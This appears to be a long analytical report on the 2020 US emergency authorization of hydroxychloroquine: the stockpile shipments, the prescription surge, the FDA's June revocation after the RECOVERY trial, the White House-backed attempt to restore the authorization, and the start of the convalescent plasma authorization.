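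The first plan was to send 400,000 tablets to pharmacies in and around New York, Detroit, Chicago and New Orleans, and 220,000 to hospitals. When a stockpile official brought up the EUA's limits, Brett Giroir, the assistant secretary for health and a Trump appointee, replied on 5 April, "The EUA matters not." He wrote that doctors could prescribe the drug because it already had FDA approval, and that pharmacies also needed it for lupus and arthritis patients. Robert Kadlec, who had approved BARDA's request for the EUA a week earlier, replied that he agreed.

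FDA Commissioner Stephen Hahn apparently agreed too, based on an email in the same chain from Peter Gaynor, head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), who told the others that he had spoken to Hahn by phone. That is second-hand, but Gaynor wrote it at the time, and Hahn publicly defended supplying outpatients in a blog post in May. Bright's complaint went further and alleged that Hahn had advocated sending the drug to pharmacies across the country, the Pink Sheet reported. Even if Hahn only agreed, he did not insist on the hospital condition that his own agency had set.

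The Post's reporting suggests that Peter Navarro, the President's trade adviser, was the main person pushing for the shipments. Bright said that Navarro had phoned him in March about a plan to send the drug to hard-hit cities, and had begun the call by asking which team Bright was on. Navarro declined to comment on that account. A White House aide who worked with Navarro's staff emailed the next order to the stockpile on 6 April. A former executive at one of the wholesalers, speaking anonymously, recalled that Navarro's instruction to the company was "You take it, you send it, you manage the distribution."

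The 6 April order sent three million tablets to each of the three big US drug wholesalers, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen. The White House ordered another 10.1 million tablets shipped on 8 April and 4 million on 9 April, but the government blacked out their destinations in the records it gave the Post. The Inspector General later reported that, of nearly 29 million tablets available, about 22 million went to wholesalers for distribution, at first to retail pharmacies, and about 6.6 million went to health authorities and hospitals under the EUA.

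### Two legal routes for the same tablet

Hydroxychloroquine tablets that the stockpile sent to state health departments under the EUA were for hospital patients only. Because the drug was already approved, the EUA's limits did not apply to pharmacies' ordinary stock, which doctors could prescribe off-label for COVID-19. Identical tablets sent to wholesalers therefore came under almost no federal limit on who could take them.

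Hahn used a version of this argument in his blog post. Sandoz and Mylan, which had donated the hydroxychloroquine, had agreed that it could go to clinical trials and to the commercial market for outpatients.

A difficulty with this argument is that Giroir's email gave two purposes for the shipments, relieving a shortage among lupus patients and supplying COVID-19 patients at home. The first needed no EUA, but if the government needed one to distribute stockpiled drugs for an off-label use, as Parasidis and colleagues wrote, the second arguably did, and the EUA did not allow it.

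### Was it for lupus patients?

HHS told the Post that the pharmacy tablets were for people with lupus who could not get their usual medicine. The FDA had indeed put chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine on its shortage list on 31 March because of a surge in demand, according to *Brief Review of Chloroquine and Hydroxychloroquine Toxicity and Management*. Giroir also mentioned lupus and arthritis at the time, so officials did not invent the explanation afterwards.

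The size of the shipments doesn't rule out ordinary use. The Post calculated that the 23 million tablets ordered that week could treat 1.4 million COVID-19 patients. Bull-Otterson, Gray and colleagues estimated in a 2020 CDC study, *Hydroxychloroquine and Chloroquine Prescribing Patterns by Provider Specialty Following Initial Reports*, that retail pharmacies filled about 400,000 prescriptions for the two drugs in a normal month. If each was for 60 tablets, a month's supply at a common lupus dose, 23 million tablets would cover about one month of ordinary use.

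The choice of cities is much harder to explain as a response to the shortage for lupus patients, which was nationwide. A senior HHS analyst wrote that the White House had directed the shipment to hospitals and pharmacies in "hard hit areas", meaning places with many COVID-19 cases. Giroir's reply also defended outpatient prescribing for COVID-19 as a purpose in its own right. Some of the officials probably did want to relieve the shortage, but the plan distributed the drug according to COVID-19 cases.

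### Where the tablets went

The emails show that the White House and HHS meant to supply retail pharmacies, but it is doubtful that they succeeded. All three wholesalers told the Post that they had not shipped the tablets to retail pharmacies, despite the request. AmerisourceBergen said it had supplied only hospitals, and McKesson said the same, except for one small order for a long-term care facility attached to a hospital. Cardinal Health said it had supplied hospitals and also long-term care facilities, which the EUA did not cover. CVS and Walgreens said they had received nothing from the stockpile.

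None of the wholesalers would say how many tablets they had distributed or where. HHS could not check, because the stockpile did not track products after they left federal custody. Under FDA guidance, states were expected to request stockpile supplies before delivery, but officials in Michigan, Illinois, New York and Louisiana said the federal government had either not told them of the plan or not involved them in the decisions.

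FEMA told Senator Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin that it had shipped 335,000 tablets to Milwaukee. Senator Baldwin's office (2020) complained in a letter that the agency would not clarify where the tablets had been delivered, or why an unproven drug had taken priority over the swabs and ventilators the state had asked for. The chairman of the state's pharmacy board asked health systems across Wisconsin and found none that had received the tablets.

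In a survey by the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists, half of 204 hospitals said they would like to return surplus hydroxychloroquine tablets, but the wholesalers would not take them back. In June, federal officials told those holding the drug that they could destroy it.

In 2023 the Inspector General could not show that anyone had broken the law, but concluded that the distribution had posed a substantial and specific danger to public health. That wording matches a category in federal whistleblower law, which protects employees who report such a danger even if no one has broken a rule. The distribution was dangerous because patients taking the tablets at home would have gone without hospital monitoring.

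If the wholesalers' accounts are accurate, three private companies prevented much of that danger, without any help from the FDA, by declining to do what the White House asked.

### The surge in prescriptions

Most people who took hydroxychloroquine at home for COVID-19 probably got it from ordinary commercial stock. Bull-Otterson and colleagues analysed a database covering 92 percent of US retail prescriptions and scaled the counts up to the whole country. They counted a prescription as new if the patient had not taken hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine in the previous 12 months. The last column gives new prescriptions from specialists who rarely prescribed these drugs before the pandemic.

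| Month | New prescriptions, 2019 | New prescriptions, 2020 | Of these, from specialists who rarely prescribed the drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 28,741 | 30,476 | 1,143 |
| March | 30,737 | 222,382 | 75,569 |
| April | 31,748 | 106,184 | 16,699 |
| May | 33,140 | 37,537 | 2,248 |
| June | 29,871 | 38,803 | 1,974 |

The database does not record diagnoses, so it cannot show directly how many of these prescriptions were for COVID-19, but the indirect evidence is strong. The unusual prescribers who wrote the most were ophthalmologists, anaesthetists and cardiologists, who do not normally treat lupus. Men, who are a small minority of lupus patients, received 19 percent of new prescriptions in March 2019 and 42 percent a year later. Some doctors may have been stocking up for themselves. California's consumer affairs department reported that health workers were hoarding the drugs and prescribing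 them for their own families.

Patients who already took the drug also bought more of it. Refills and similar repeat prescriptions rose by about 160,000 between March 2019 and March 2020, accounting for 45 percent of the total increase. *Outpatient hydroxychloroquine prescribing at a large academic health system* found that prescriptions there had more than doubled in March, but only two of 187 written in the last week of the month were for COVID-19. Most continued an existing treatment, and some patients had asked for more because they feared a shortage. A clinic with many rheumatology patients is not typical of the country, but the finding suggests that not all of the surge was COVID-19 treatment.

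### The President's statements or the EUA?

The EUA cannot have started the March surge in prescriptions, because it was issued on 28 March. New retail prescriptions rose sevenfold that month, then fell by half in April, when the EUA was in force throughout. Shipments from the stockpile began only after the EUA was issued. Bull-Otterson and colleagues misdate the EUA to 20 March, which makes it look as if the surge could have followed it. Shortages and new state limits may have held down April's figures, so the EUA could still have encouraged some prescribing that the monthly totals don't show.

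Evidence from before the EUA suggests that publicity increased demand for the drugs. *Impact of Trump's Promotion of Unproven COVID-19 Treatments and Subsequent Internet Trends* found that Google searches for chloroquine peaked on 19 March, the day the President praised the drugs at the White House. Searches for hydroxychloroquine followed a similar pattern, with another peak on 4 April, when he retweeted a study in its favour. On 24 March, a director of the drug maker Teva wrote of "heightened demand for chloroquines after the President's press conferences", in an email that the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis later published. The email is useful evidence because a manufacturer has good information about its own orders, but it gives one person's explanation for them.

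Demand also jumped in countries where the EUA had no force. According to *Changes in dispensing of medicines proposed for re-purposing*, Australian pharmacies dispensed about twice as much hydroxychloroquine in March as past trends predicted, and people who already took it accounted for 78 percent of the excess. *A temporary regulation to manage an impending shortage* found that the number of people filling hydroxychloroquine prescriptions in the Stockholm region more than tripled between early January and late March, then dropped in the first week of April.

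These comparisons show that the EUA did not cause the initial rush, but they do not show that the President alone did. Australians and Swedes could also hear him and read about the French study. In the United States, the Fox News host Laura Ingraham devoted much of her programme on 16 March to a lawyer who said the drug would prevent infection. On 21 March, the President cited the French study on Twitter and called for the drugs to be used immediately. These events happened within a few days, and no study here separates his influence from that of the news he was amplifying.

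The EUA may have had more effect inside hospitals, which the retail data exclude. *Association Between X/Twitter and Prescribing Behavior During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Helgeson, Mudgalkar et al., 2024) used inpatient and outpatient records from 48 US hospitals and other data partners. New hydroxychloroquine prescriptions in those records peaked at 3,411 on 2 April, five days after the EUA and about six times the pre-pandemic median. The timing is equally consistent with an effect of the authorization and with the number of people falling ill, and the study did not try to separate the two.

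Helgeson and colleagues tested whether the number of tweets about the drug on one day helped to predict prescriptions on the next, and found that it did. But such a link can arise when doctors and Twitter users react to the same news. Tweets peaked on 5 April, three days after prescriptions, so the peak in tweets cannot have caused the peak in prescriptions.

### Patients who already depended on the drug

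Lupus and rheumatoid arthritis can flare when patients run out of hydroxychloroquine. In *Difficulties and Psychological Impact of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, a French survey of 536 lupus patients, the shortage affected almost a quarter of those taking the drug, and some had to stop for a time. Conditions in the US may have differed, so the figure is only a rough guide to what American patients faced.

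*Hydroxychloroquine non-availability during COVID-19 pandemic and its relation to anxiety level* examined the medical consequences of the shortage in 320 patients. It affected 81 percent of those with arthritis and 73 percent of those with lupus. Affected patients were more anxious, but their disease did not become significantly more active. This is weak reassurance, because the change in disease activity fell just short of the usual threshold for significance in both groups. The drug also stays in the body for weeks, which may have protected patients through a short gap in treatment.

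Several US states responded with their own limits. New Jersey's pharmacy board required a diagnosis on each hydroxychloroquine prescription, required a positive test, and capped the supply at 14 days. Texas had similar rules from May to July. Unlike the EUA, these rules covered ordinary pharmacy stock.

Grimm and Taitsman (2021), in *Why drug prescriptions should include diagnoses*, used the surge to argue that prescriptions generally should include the patient's diagnosis. Both were senior officials in the HHS Inspector General's office. Such a rule would have let pharmacists put lupus patients first and let investigators test the claim that the stockpile tablets were meant for those patients.

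### Poisonings

The evidence on poisonings is weaker than the news coverage suggested. US poison centres recorded 42 percent more exposures to the two drugs from January to April 2020 than in the same months of 2019. Ghai, Sabour and colleagues (2023) cite this figure in *Exposures to Bleach, Peroxide, Disinfectants, Antimalarials, and Ivermectin*, but they found no significant change in their own analysis of calls to California's poison control system from 2015 to 2021.

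The two results can both be right. California received only about nine calls a month about these drugs, so a 42 percent rise would have meant roughly four more, which is easy to miss when monthly figures vary. An "exposure" means any actual or suspected contact with a drug, such as a toddler finding a grandparent's arthritis tablets. With more of the drug in people's homes, accidents could have risen even if nobody had tried to treat themselves.

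## Hydroxychloroquine, June to August 2020: revocation and the attempt to reverse it

The FDA revoked the authorization for hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine on 15 June 2020, 79 days after issuing it. BARDA, which had requested the authorization, also requested the revocation, and the FDA agreed the same day. The agency concluded that the drugs now failed both parts of the legal test, because it was no longer reasonable to believe that they might work against COVID-19 or that their benefits outweighed their risks. It maintained that they had passed the test in March.

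Doubts inside the FDA went back two months. On 13 April, principal deputy commissioner Amy Abernethy texted Commissioner Hahn that a recent study had found chloroquine potentially unsafe, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. On 24 April, the agency publicly warned against using chloroquine or hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 outside a hospital or clinical trial because of the risk of heart rhythm problems. Between 15 and 28 May, its staff completed internal reviews of the dosing, the side effects and the published studies of treated patients. The leaders of a large British trial sent the agency their results on 10 June, and it revoked the authorization five days later.

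### The dosing error

The laboratory case for the drugs depended on a computer model's prediction that their concentration in the lungs would be much higher than the concentration that halved viral activity in cultured cells. In May, the FDA's pharmacologists reviewed the papers behind this comparison again and found that the two figures measured different things.

Both drugs build up inside cells. The laboratory figure was the concentration in the liquid around the cells, but the lung figure was for whole tissue, including the drug inside its cells. As an invented example, suppose the drug halves viral activity when the liquid in the dish contains 1 unit, and cells absorb it until they hold 500 times as much as the liquid around them. The cells in the dish then hold 500 units. If the fluid around a patient's lung cells contains only 0.1 units, those cells hold 50. Comparing the 50 in the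 lung with the 1 in the liquid makes the dose look 50 times as high as needed, even though the lung cells hold only a tenth as much drug as the cells in the dish.

The pharmacologists said the laboratory figure should be compared with the concentration of free drug in a patient's blood plasma, which should roughly match the concentration in the fluid around the lung cells. On that basis, the doses suggested under the EUA were far too low to affect the virus, and a dose high enough to do so would have been too toxic. Their calculation assumed that lung cells take up the drug about as strongly as cultured cells do. They also acknowledged that the drugs might help some patients by calming the immune system, which would not require an antiviral concentration.

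The pharmacologists were re-examining papers that the FDA had relied on in March, so an equally careful review at the time might have removed the main reason to expect an antiviral effect. But most of the published papers that predicted such an effect had relied on the same mistaken method.

### The Tang trial

The French study of March 2020 had suggested that hydroxychloroquine cleared the virus faster. Tang et al. tested this in China by randomly assigning 150 hospital patients to standard care, half with hydroxychloroquine and half without. The typical patient tested negative after eight days on the drug and seven days without it. The researchers stopped the trial early, but too low a dose is unlikely to explain the result. They gave 1,200 milligrams a day for three days and then 800, which for most of the treatment was at least twice the daily dose the FDA had suggested.

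The FDA also looked at studies without random assignment, which contradicted each other. In one, patients on chloroquine cleared the virus in a median of three days, compared with nine for earlier patients who had not taken it. In another, patients on hydroxychloroquine took 17 days, compared with 10 for the comparison group. Differences between the patients who received the drug and those who did not could easily produce results in either direction.

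In March the FDA had also assumed that clearing the virus faster would help patients recover. By June it had found no data to support that assumption either.

The FDA's third ground for revocation was that US treatment guidelines did not recommend the drugs outside trials. This added little, for the same reason that the favourable foreign guidelines had added little in March. On 11 June, six days after the British trial's result was announced, the National Institutes of Health changed its guideline to recommend against the drugs.

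### The RECOVERY trial

That trial, called RECOVERY, provided by far the strongest evidence. The University of Oxford ran it in 176 British hospitals. Its comparison of hydroxychloroquine with usual care opened on 25 March, three days before the FDA issued the EUA. Between then and 5 June, the trial enrolled 11,197 people across all its treatments, about 15 percent of all COVID-19 patients in UK hospitals during that period. A computer randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of several treatments. To keep the work manageable in a crisis, staff filled in a single online follow-up form for each patient.

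On 4 June, an independent committee examined the hydroxychloroquine results at the request of the British medicines regulator and advised the lead investigators to examine them too. The next day, the investigators stopped enrolling patients for the drug and announced that it had not helped.

In the preliminary results, 25.7 percent of the 1,542 patients on hydroxychloroquine had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5 percent of the 3,132 on usual care. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates, was 1.11, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.26. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a higher ratio means more deaths on the drug.

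The interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Because it includes 1, the trial did not establish that hydroxychloroquine killed patients. But the FDA mainly needed to know whether the drug could be saving a worthwhile number of lives, which depends most on the lower end of the interval. A true ratio of 0.98 would mean the drug prevented about four deaths per 1,000 hospital patients, and a ratio of 1.26 would mean it caused about 50. A small trial with the same ratio might have had an interval from 0.5 to 2.5, which would not have ruled out that the drug halved deaths.

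The FDA noted two limitations. Follow-up was complete for only about 80 percent of patients, and everyone knew who was taking the drug. The second matters less here than in most trials because the outcome was death, which a doctor's expectations are much less likely to bias than a judgment about whether a patient has improved.

Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) published the full results in October, and completing the follow-up had changed them little. Mortality was 27.0 percent on hydroxychloroquine and 25.0 percent on usual care. Patients on the drug typically stayed in hospital for 16 days, compared with 13 for those on usual care. Among patients not on a ventilator at the start, 30.7 percent of the hydroxychloroquine group later needed a ventilator or died, compared with 26.9 percent of the usual care group. The confidence interval for that last comparison excludes 1, which suggests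 harm, although the researchers did not adjust for testing several outcomes.

### Later evidence from hospital patients

*Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* (Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues, 2021) combined published trials with unpublished results requested from investigators. *Efficacy and Safety of Hydroxychloroquine for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients*, by another group, pooled 13 trials. The table compares their results with RECOVERY's. The types of ratio differ slightly, but in every row a figure above 1 means more deaths with hydroxychloroquine.

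| Evidence | Patients | Ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECOVERY, preliminary | 4,674 | 1.11 | 0.98 to 1.26 |
| RECOVERY, final | 4,716 | 1.09 | 0.97 to 1.23 |
| Axfors and colleagues, 26 trials | 10,012, mostly in hospital | 1.11 | 1.02 to 1.20 |
| *Efficacy and Safety of Hydroxychloroquine*, 13 trials | 18,540 | 1.08 | 1.00 to 1.16 |

These four results are not independent. RECOVERY supplied 47 percent of the patients in the analysis by Axfors and colleagues, and the World Health Organization's Solidarity trial supplied 19 percent. Together, the four results make a useful benefit in hospital patients very unlikely and a small increase in deaths fairly likely.

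RECOVERY gave patients 2,000 milligrams of hydroxychloroquine in the first 24 hours and 800 a day after that, whereas the FDA had suggested 800 and then 400. To give the drug its best chance, the investigators had aimed for the highest level they considered safe, but toxicity might have cancelled out a real benefit. Axfors and colleagues checked this by pooling the lower-dose trials separately, and found a ratio of 0.97, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.30. That result is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit at lower doses, but it gives no positive reason to expect one.

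### Heart problems and the missing denominator

The FDA's safety reviewers searched the agency's adverse event database, the medical literature and records of calls to poison centres. By 6 May they had found 347 cases of side effects in people taking hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, and 38 in people taking chloroquine. Of these, 109 involved serious heart problems, and 25 of those patients died. In 80 of the 109, the drug had apparently delayed the heart's electrical recovery between beats, a known side effect.

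It is hard to tell how many of these deaths the drugs caused. Of the 109 patients, 92 were also taking at least one other drug that delays the heart's recovery in the same way, and 75 were taking azithromycin, the antibiotic in the French combination. COVID-19 can also inflame the heart.

The reviewers could not calculate a rate because nobody knew how many people had taken the drugs. Twenty-five deaths among 10,000 patients would be a death rate 100 times as high as 25 among a million. The number of cases was also uncertain, since doctors do not report every side effect and may report more of them after a public warning. Only five of the cases were identified as involving hydroxychloroquine received through the EUA, so the data are almost no help in judging the safety of the authorized use.

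The reviewers also found four cases of methaemoglobinaemia, a condition in which the blood carries oxygen poorly, and two of those patients died. Neither drug's label listed this side effect.

Unlike the database, RECOVERY had a comparison group, so it could measure whether heart problems were more common on hydroxychloroquine. Horby and colleagues found that deaths from heart causes were 0.4 percentage points more common on the drug, though there were very few such deaths. They found no significant difference in new heart rhythm problems, but they began recording these only on 12 May and had data for fewer than half the patients. They also excluded patients with a known delay in the heart's electrical recovery. The danger to the heart was therefore probably small in patients screened by doctors, but the trial didn't measure the danger to people taking the drug unmonitored at home.

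The FDA had to weigh hydroxychloroquine's benefits against its risks. Once the expected benefit had fallen to roughly nothing, even a small risk of death was enough to justify revoking the authorization.

### What doctors reported under the EUA

The FDA had made health workers who prescribed the drugs under the EUA responsible for reporting each patient's outcome on an online form. By 22 May, the Strategic National Stockpile had sent about 2.4 million seven-day courses of hydroxychloroquine to state and local health authorities. By 26 May, BARDA had received outcomes for 1,763 patients, all but one of them on hydroxychloroquine.

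Dividing 1,763 by 2.4 million would not give a reporting rate, because a course sent to a state was not necessarily given to a patient. The FDA did not know how many courses the states had passed on to hospitals, and many hospitals had tablets they did not want. The 2.4 million also cannot be compared with the April tablet figures. At the FDA's suggested dose, seven days of treatment takes 16 tablets, so 2.4 million courses would require about 38 million, more than the nearly 29 million that the Inspector General later counted as available. The two counts must have a different basis. Neither shows how many people took the drug, but it is hard to believe that 1,763 was more than a small share of them.

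Of the hydroxychloroquine patients with a reported outcome, 68.3 percent had left hospital and 31.7 percent had died. The death rate was high, but 62 percent of these patients had been severely or critically ill when treatment began, and there was no comparison group from which to estimate how many would have died without the drug. The forms were also incomplete, with the patient's sex missing from 42 percent of them. The FDA gave these data almost no weight in its decision.

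RECOVERY settled the question for hospital patients with 1,561 people on hydroxychloroquine, fewer than the number whose outcomes doctors had reported to BARDA. Unlike those reports, the trial assigned patients at random and had a comparison group. The main US government trial in hospital patients had enrolled just over 400 of its planned 510 patients by June, although the drug was in wide use. Horby and colleagues cite a New York hospital where 59 percent of 1,376 COVID-19 patients received it in March and April.

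### What the revocation left in place

After the revocation, companies could still ship approved hydroxychloroquine, and doctors could still prescribe it off-label for COVID-19. The stockpile's chloroquine was unapproved, so nobody could lawfully ship it between states anymore. Hospital patients who had already started either drug could finish their course if their doctor thought it necessary. The Infectious Diseases Society of America supported the revocation, according to CIDRAP's *FDA revokes emergency use for hydroxychloroquine, chloroquine*.

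Some states went further than the FDA. Arkansas and Kansas cited the revocation when they changed their guidance on the drugs, and Arkansas advised against using them in or out of hospital. People could mistake the revocation for a prohibition as easily as the authorization for proof that the drugs worked.

The FDA let clinical trials continue, explaining that uncertainty about a drug can justify a trial even if the drug does not meet the stricter criteria for an EUA. That is a sensible reading of the law, but it weakens one defence of the March decision. If researchers can properly test a drug that does not qualify for an EUA, the trials under way in March were not a sufficient reason to grant one.

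### The request written in the White House

The day after the revocation, Hahn's chief of staff texted Stacy Amin, the FDA's chief counsel, that the White House was upset with Hahn and asked her to keep it between them. Peter Navarro, the trade adviser who had pushed for the April shipments to pharmacies, was already working to restore the authorization. Steven Hatfill, an adjunct assistant professor at George Washington University, helped him. Navarro had brought Hatfill into the White House as a full-time volunteer and medical adviser.

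Most of what is known about their campaign comes from a report that the Democratic majority of the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published in August 2022. Republicans had attacked the panel's work as politically motivated, Stars and Stripes reported. The majority chose which emails to quote and described the people involved in hostile terms. But the emails are good evidence of who did what, and Hatfill acknowledged through a spokesperson that he had worked with the hospital group at the centre of the story.

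That group was Henry Ford Health System in Detroit. In late June, Navarro told Hatfill to write a critique of the revocation and a new EUA request. Hatfill sent him a signed draft on 30 June, then chose Henry Ford to submit the request and passed the text to William O'Neill, a cardiologist there. In an earlier email, Hatfill had told O'Neill, "NEVER mention the White House together with my name".

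Henry Ford published a favourable study of the drug on 1 July. The next day, Hatfill emailed O'Neill from a private address to say he needed the signed request within the hour, and O'Neill sent it. Henry Ford filed the request with the FDA on 6 July. Within a day, President Trump praised the study on Twitter and told the FDA to "act now".

The subcommittee identified no rule against a White House aide drafting a hospital's request. But hiding the aide's role was harmful because the FDA could have mistaken the application for the independent judgment of a large hospital group, backed by doctors with experience of the drug. FDA staff had also helped write BARDA's request in March, but both agencies knew who had written it.

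Hahn told the subcommittee that Navarro kept insisting the data met the legal standard, and that this was inappropriate pressure. On 5 August, Navarro was due to present his views on the drug to the panel that wrote the National Institutes of Health's treatment guidelines. Hatfill was angry after the meeting and sent Navarro a plan in which an outside panel would review the evidence, the attorney general could then investigate the guideline panel, and Navarro would ask Hahn to restore the EUA. Hatfill predicted that cases would begin to fall within two weeks of starting outpatient treatment, and asked if that wasn't about when "some sort of voting goes on". This is direct evidence that Hatfill had the election in mind. It does not establish that Navarro did, and both men seem to have believed that the drug worked.

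While the request was pending, officials at HHS worked on another way to encourage the drug's use. On 28 July the department's general counsel, Robert Charrow, circulated a draft document correctly emphasizing that doctors could still prescribe hydroxychloroquine off-label for COVID-19. But an adviser in the public affairs office wanted to delete the word "serious" from a warning about adverse events. The subcommittee could not establish who had ordered the document.

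### The Henry Ford study

Doctors at Henry Ford had reviewed the records of 2,541 patients treated in the group's six hospitals between 10 March and 2 May. About 13 percent of those who received hydroxychloroquine died, compared with 26 percent of those who did not.

The study was far larger than the French one but shared its basic flaw, which was that doctors, rather than random assignment, determined who received the drug. Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease specialist, told Congress in late July that the study was flawed and that many of its patients had also received steroids. RECOVERY had found in June that one steroid, dexamethasone, reduced deaths from COVID-19. If Henry Ford's doctors gave steroids more often to patients on hydroxychloroquine, the steroids could account for some of the difference. Random assignment largely prevents this problem. In RECOVERY's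 randomized comparison, 9.1 percent of the hydroxychloroquine group and 9.2 percent of the usual-care group received dexamethasone.

Statistical adjustment can correct for treatments and illnesses that hospitals record, but not for a doctor's unrecorded judgment that a patient is too frail for a drug or too close to death to benefit. In an open letter in August, two Henry Ford executives conceded that observational studies can never fully account for how doctors choose treatments. They also complained that politics had made objective discussion of the drug impossible.

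The size of the effect is another reason to doubt the Henry Ford result. If hydroxychloroquine halved deaths in hospital patients, RECOVERY should have found a ratio near 0.5, but the lower end of its confidence interval was 0.98. Both results could be right only if Henry Ford had treated very different patients or used the drug in a very different way.

### Denial, and the argument for early treatment

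The FDA denied the request on 10 August, in a letter from the director of its Office of New Drugs. Accounts differ on what Henry Ford had asked for. The subcommittee wrote that the request covered prevention and the treatment of early infections, and Hahn remembered it as a request for outpatient use. But in *FDA Denies Henry Ford Health Request To Use Hydroxychloroquine For COVID-19 Patients* (2020), the Detroit Free Press reported that patients would have had to meet the criteria of Henry Ford's study, which included being hospitalized.

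The difference matters because RECOVERY's results covered only hospital patients. The campaign's best argument was that an antiviral has to be given early, before the patient needs hospital care. Three Republican senators, Ron Johnson, Mike Lee and Ted Cruz, made this argument to Hahn in a letter of 18 August, released as the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Johnson, Lee, Cruz Call for Explanation into FDA’s Emergency Use Authorization Decisions* (2020). They asked for the studies showing that the drug did not help outpatients in the first seven days of symptoms. Hatfill appears to have edited a draft of the letter.

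The question was fair, because the typical patient in RECOVERY had already had symptoms for nine days, and Horby and colleagues said their findings did not cover prevention or milder illness outside hospital. The senators' evidence was much weaker. They passed on doctors' claims that death rates were low in India, Turkey, South Korea and Morocco, where the drug was widely used. Countries also differ in population age, how many people they test and how they count deaths, so such comparisons reveal little about one drug.

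Some evidence already pointed against early treatment. The dosing error also applied to outpatients, because the dose would leave too little free drug in the lungs even in mild cases. In RECOVERY, patients who had been ill for a week or less did no better on the drug than those who had been ill longer. Outpatients also had less to gain, because few of them would die without the drug, and nobody would be monitoring their hearts for side effects.

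Later trials have given the argument little support:

- In *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine*, 7 of 190 high-risk patients in the community who took the drug went into hospital or died, compared with 6 of 194 who did not. The numbers are too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. Patients on the drug recovered in a median of seven days, against nine for the others, but they knew what they were taking, which can easily influence how soon people say they feel better.
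- For prevention, *Impact of Prophylactic Hydroxychloroquine on People at High Risk of COVID-19* pooled five randomized trials with 5,579 participants and found essentially no difference in infections, though its authors rated the evidence as low quality.

Navarro and Hatfill dispute this. When the subcommittee published its report in 2022, Hatfill said they had never wrongly pressured anyone and had followed the studies available at the time. Navarro called the report partisan and said it repeated a deadly lie that a safe and powerful drug was dangerous. He has a point about safety, since decades of use had shown that most people with malaria or lupus tolerate hydroxychloroquine well, but that record does not show that it is powerful against COVID-19. Henry Ford said it had stopped using the drug when its own studies found it ineffective, and that it would investigate the report's allegations.

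### Why the second request failed

The July request came with a larger favourable study than the one the FDA granted in March. It covered 2,541 patients, while the French paper had analysed 36. The legal test was the same, and the White House was again pressing the FDA to grant the request.

The obvious difference between March and July was that RECOVERY had reported a definite result. In March, officials had no large randomized trial to cite, and the "may be effective" standard let them rely on hope instead. By July, an official who wanted to refuse could cite that result and the FDA's own finding that the doses were too low.

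The campaign also had much less support inside the government than in March, when Azar had passed down the instruction and Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary for preparedness, had approved BARDA's request. Kadlec told the subcommittee that after the revocation the drug was "a dead issue to me", and Hatfill had told O'Neill to keep him off the emails. Senator Johnson met the President's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, in late August and reported that Meadows would ask Azar to issue whatever approval HHS could. Johnson added that nobody in the administration except the President, Meadows and Navarro wanted anything to do with the drug.

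Both explanations are probably right, and they are hard to separate because the trial result was one reason so few officials were willing to help. A more determined Secretary could have tried to overrule the FDA, but Azar did not, and the FDA never restored the authorization. FDAnews' *Court Denies Call for FDA to Approve Hydroxychloroquine Treatment for COVID-19* (2020) reported in October that a federal court in Michigan had refused a physicians' group's request to make the agency renew it.

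## Convalescent plasma, August 2020: the authorization and the 35 percent claim

On 12 August 2020, two days after the FDA refused to restore the hydroxychloroquine authorization, HHS asked the agency to authorize convalescent plasma, the liquid part of blood from people who had recovered from COVID-19. The FDA agreed on 23 August, the day before the Republican National Convention opened. At the White House that evening, Commissioner Stephen Hahn claimed that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 people sick with the disease. He apologized a day later. The White House had again pressed for a quick decision. This time FDA scientists wanted the EUA, and scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) resisted it.

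### The treatment and the Mayo Clinic programme

People who recover from an infection carry antibodies against it, proteins that can attach to a virus and block it. A transfusion of their plasma gives those antibodies to a patient whose body has not yet made enough of its own. In theory, plasma should help most when doctors give it early and when its concentration of antibodies, or titer, is high. In the laboratory test the FDA relied on most, a titer of 250 meant that plasma diluted about 250-fold still prevented half of the infection in a dish of cells.

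Doctors have used convalescent plasma since the influenza pandemic of 1918, mostly without good trials. The best precedent was a randomized trial of 188 people with Argentine haemorrhagic fever, described in *FDA updates evidence to support the Emergency Use for COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma* (2020), an FDA statement reprinted by Healthcare Purchasing News. Of those who received plasma from recovered patients, 1.1 percent died, compared with 16.5 percent of those who received ordinary plasma.

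In spring 2020, doctors were sending the FDA hundreds of requests a day to use convalescent plasma on individual patients. In early April the agency replaced these requests with a national expanded access programme, which the Mayo Clinic, a large non-profit hospital group, ran with money from BARDA. According to HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Request for Convalescent Plasma for the Treatment of Patients*, hospitals had enrolled 85,719 patients by 4 August and treated 56,472 of them, at 2,738 sites. Enrolment eventually passed 100,000.

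The programme's main purpose was to get plasma to patients, so everyone who enrolled was supposed to receive it and there was no untreated comparison group. Its second purpose was to check safety, and its last was to explore whether plasma worked. The organizers collected little data so that busy hospitals would take part. Hahn later told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that the FDA had struggled to persuade academic researchers to run randomized trials.

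In April, with hospitals in New York overwhelmed, this was an understandable choice. By August it looked much worse, because more than 70,000 people had received plasma, while the RECOVERY trial had needed fewer than 5,000 hospital patients to settle whether hydroxychloroquine worked for them. Plasma was also scarce, so a lottery could have rationed the available units fairly and served as a randomized trial. David Boulware, an infectious disease specialist at the University of Minnesota, complained that the programme was meant as a short bridge and that, tens of thousands of patients later, nobody knew how much plasma helped.

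### Comparing plasma with plasma

Analysts had no untreated patients for comparison, so they compared patients who had received plasma with high antibody levels with those who had received plasma with low levels. If the antibodies were saving lives, patients who received more of them should have died less often.

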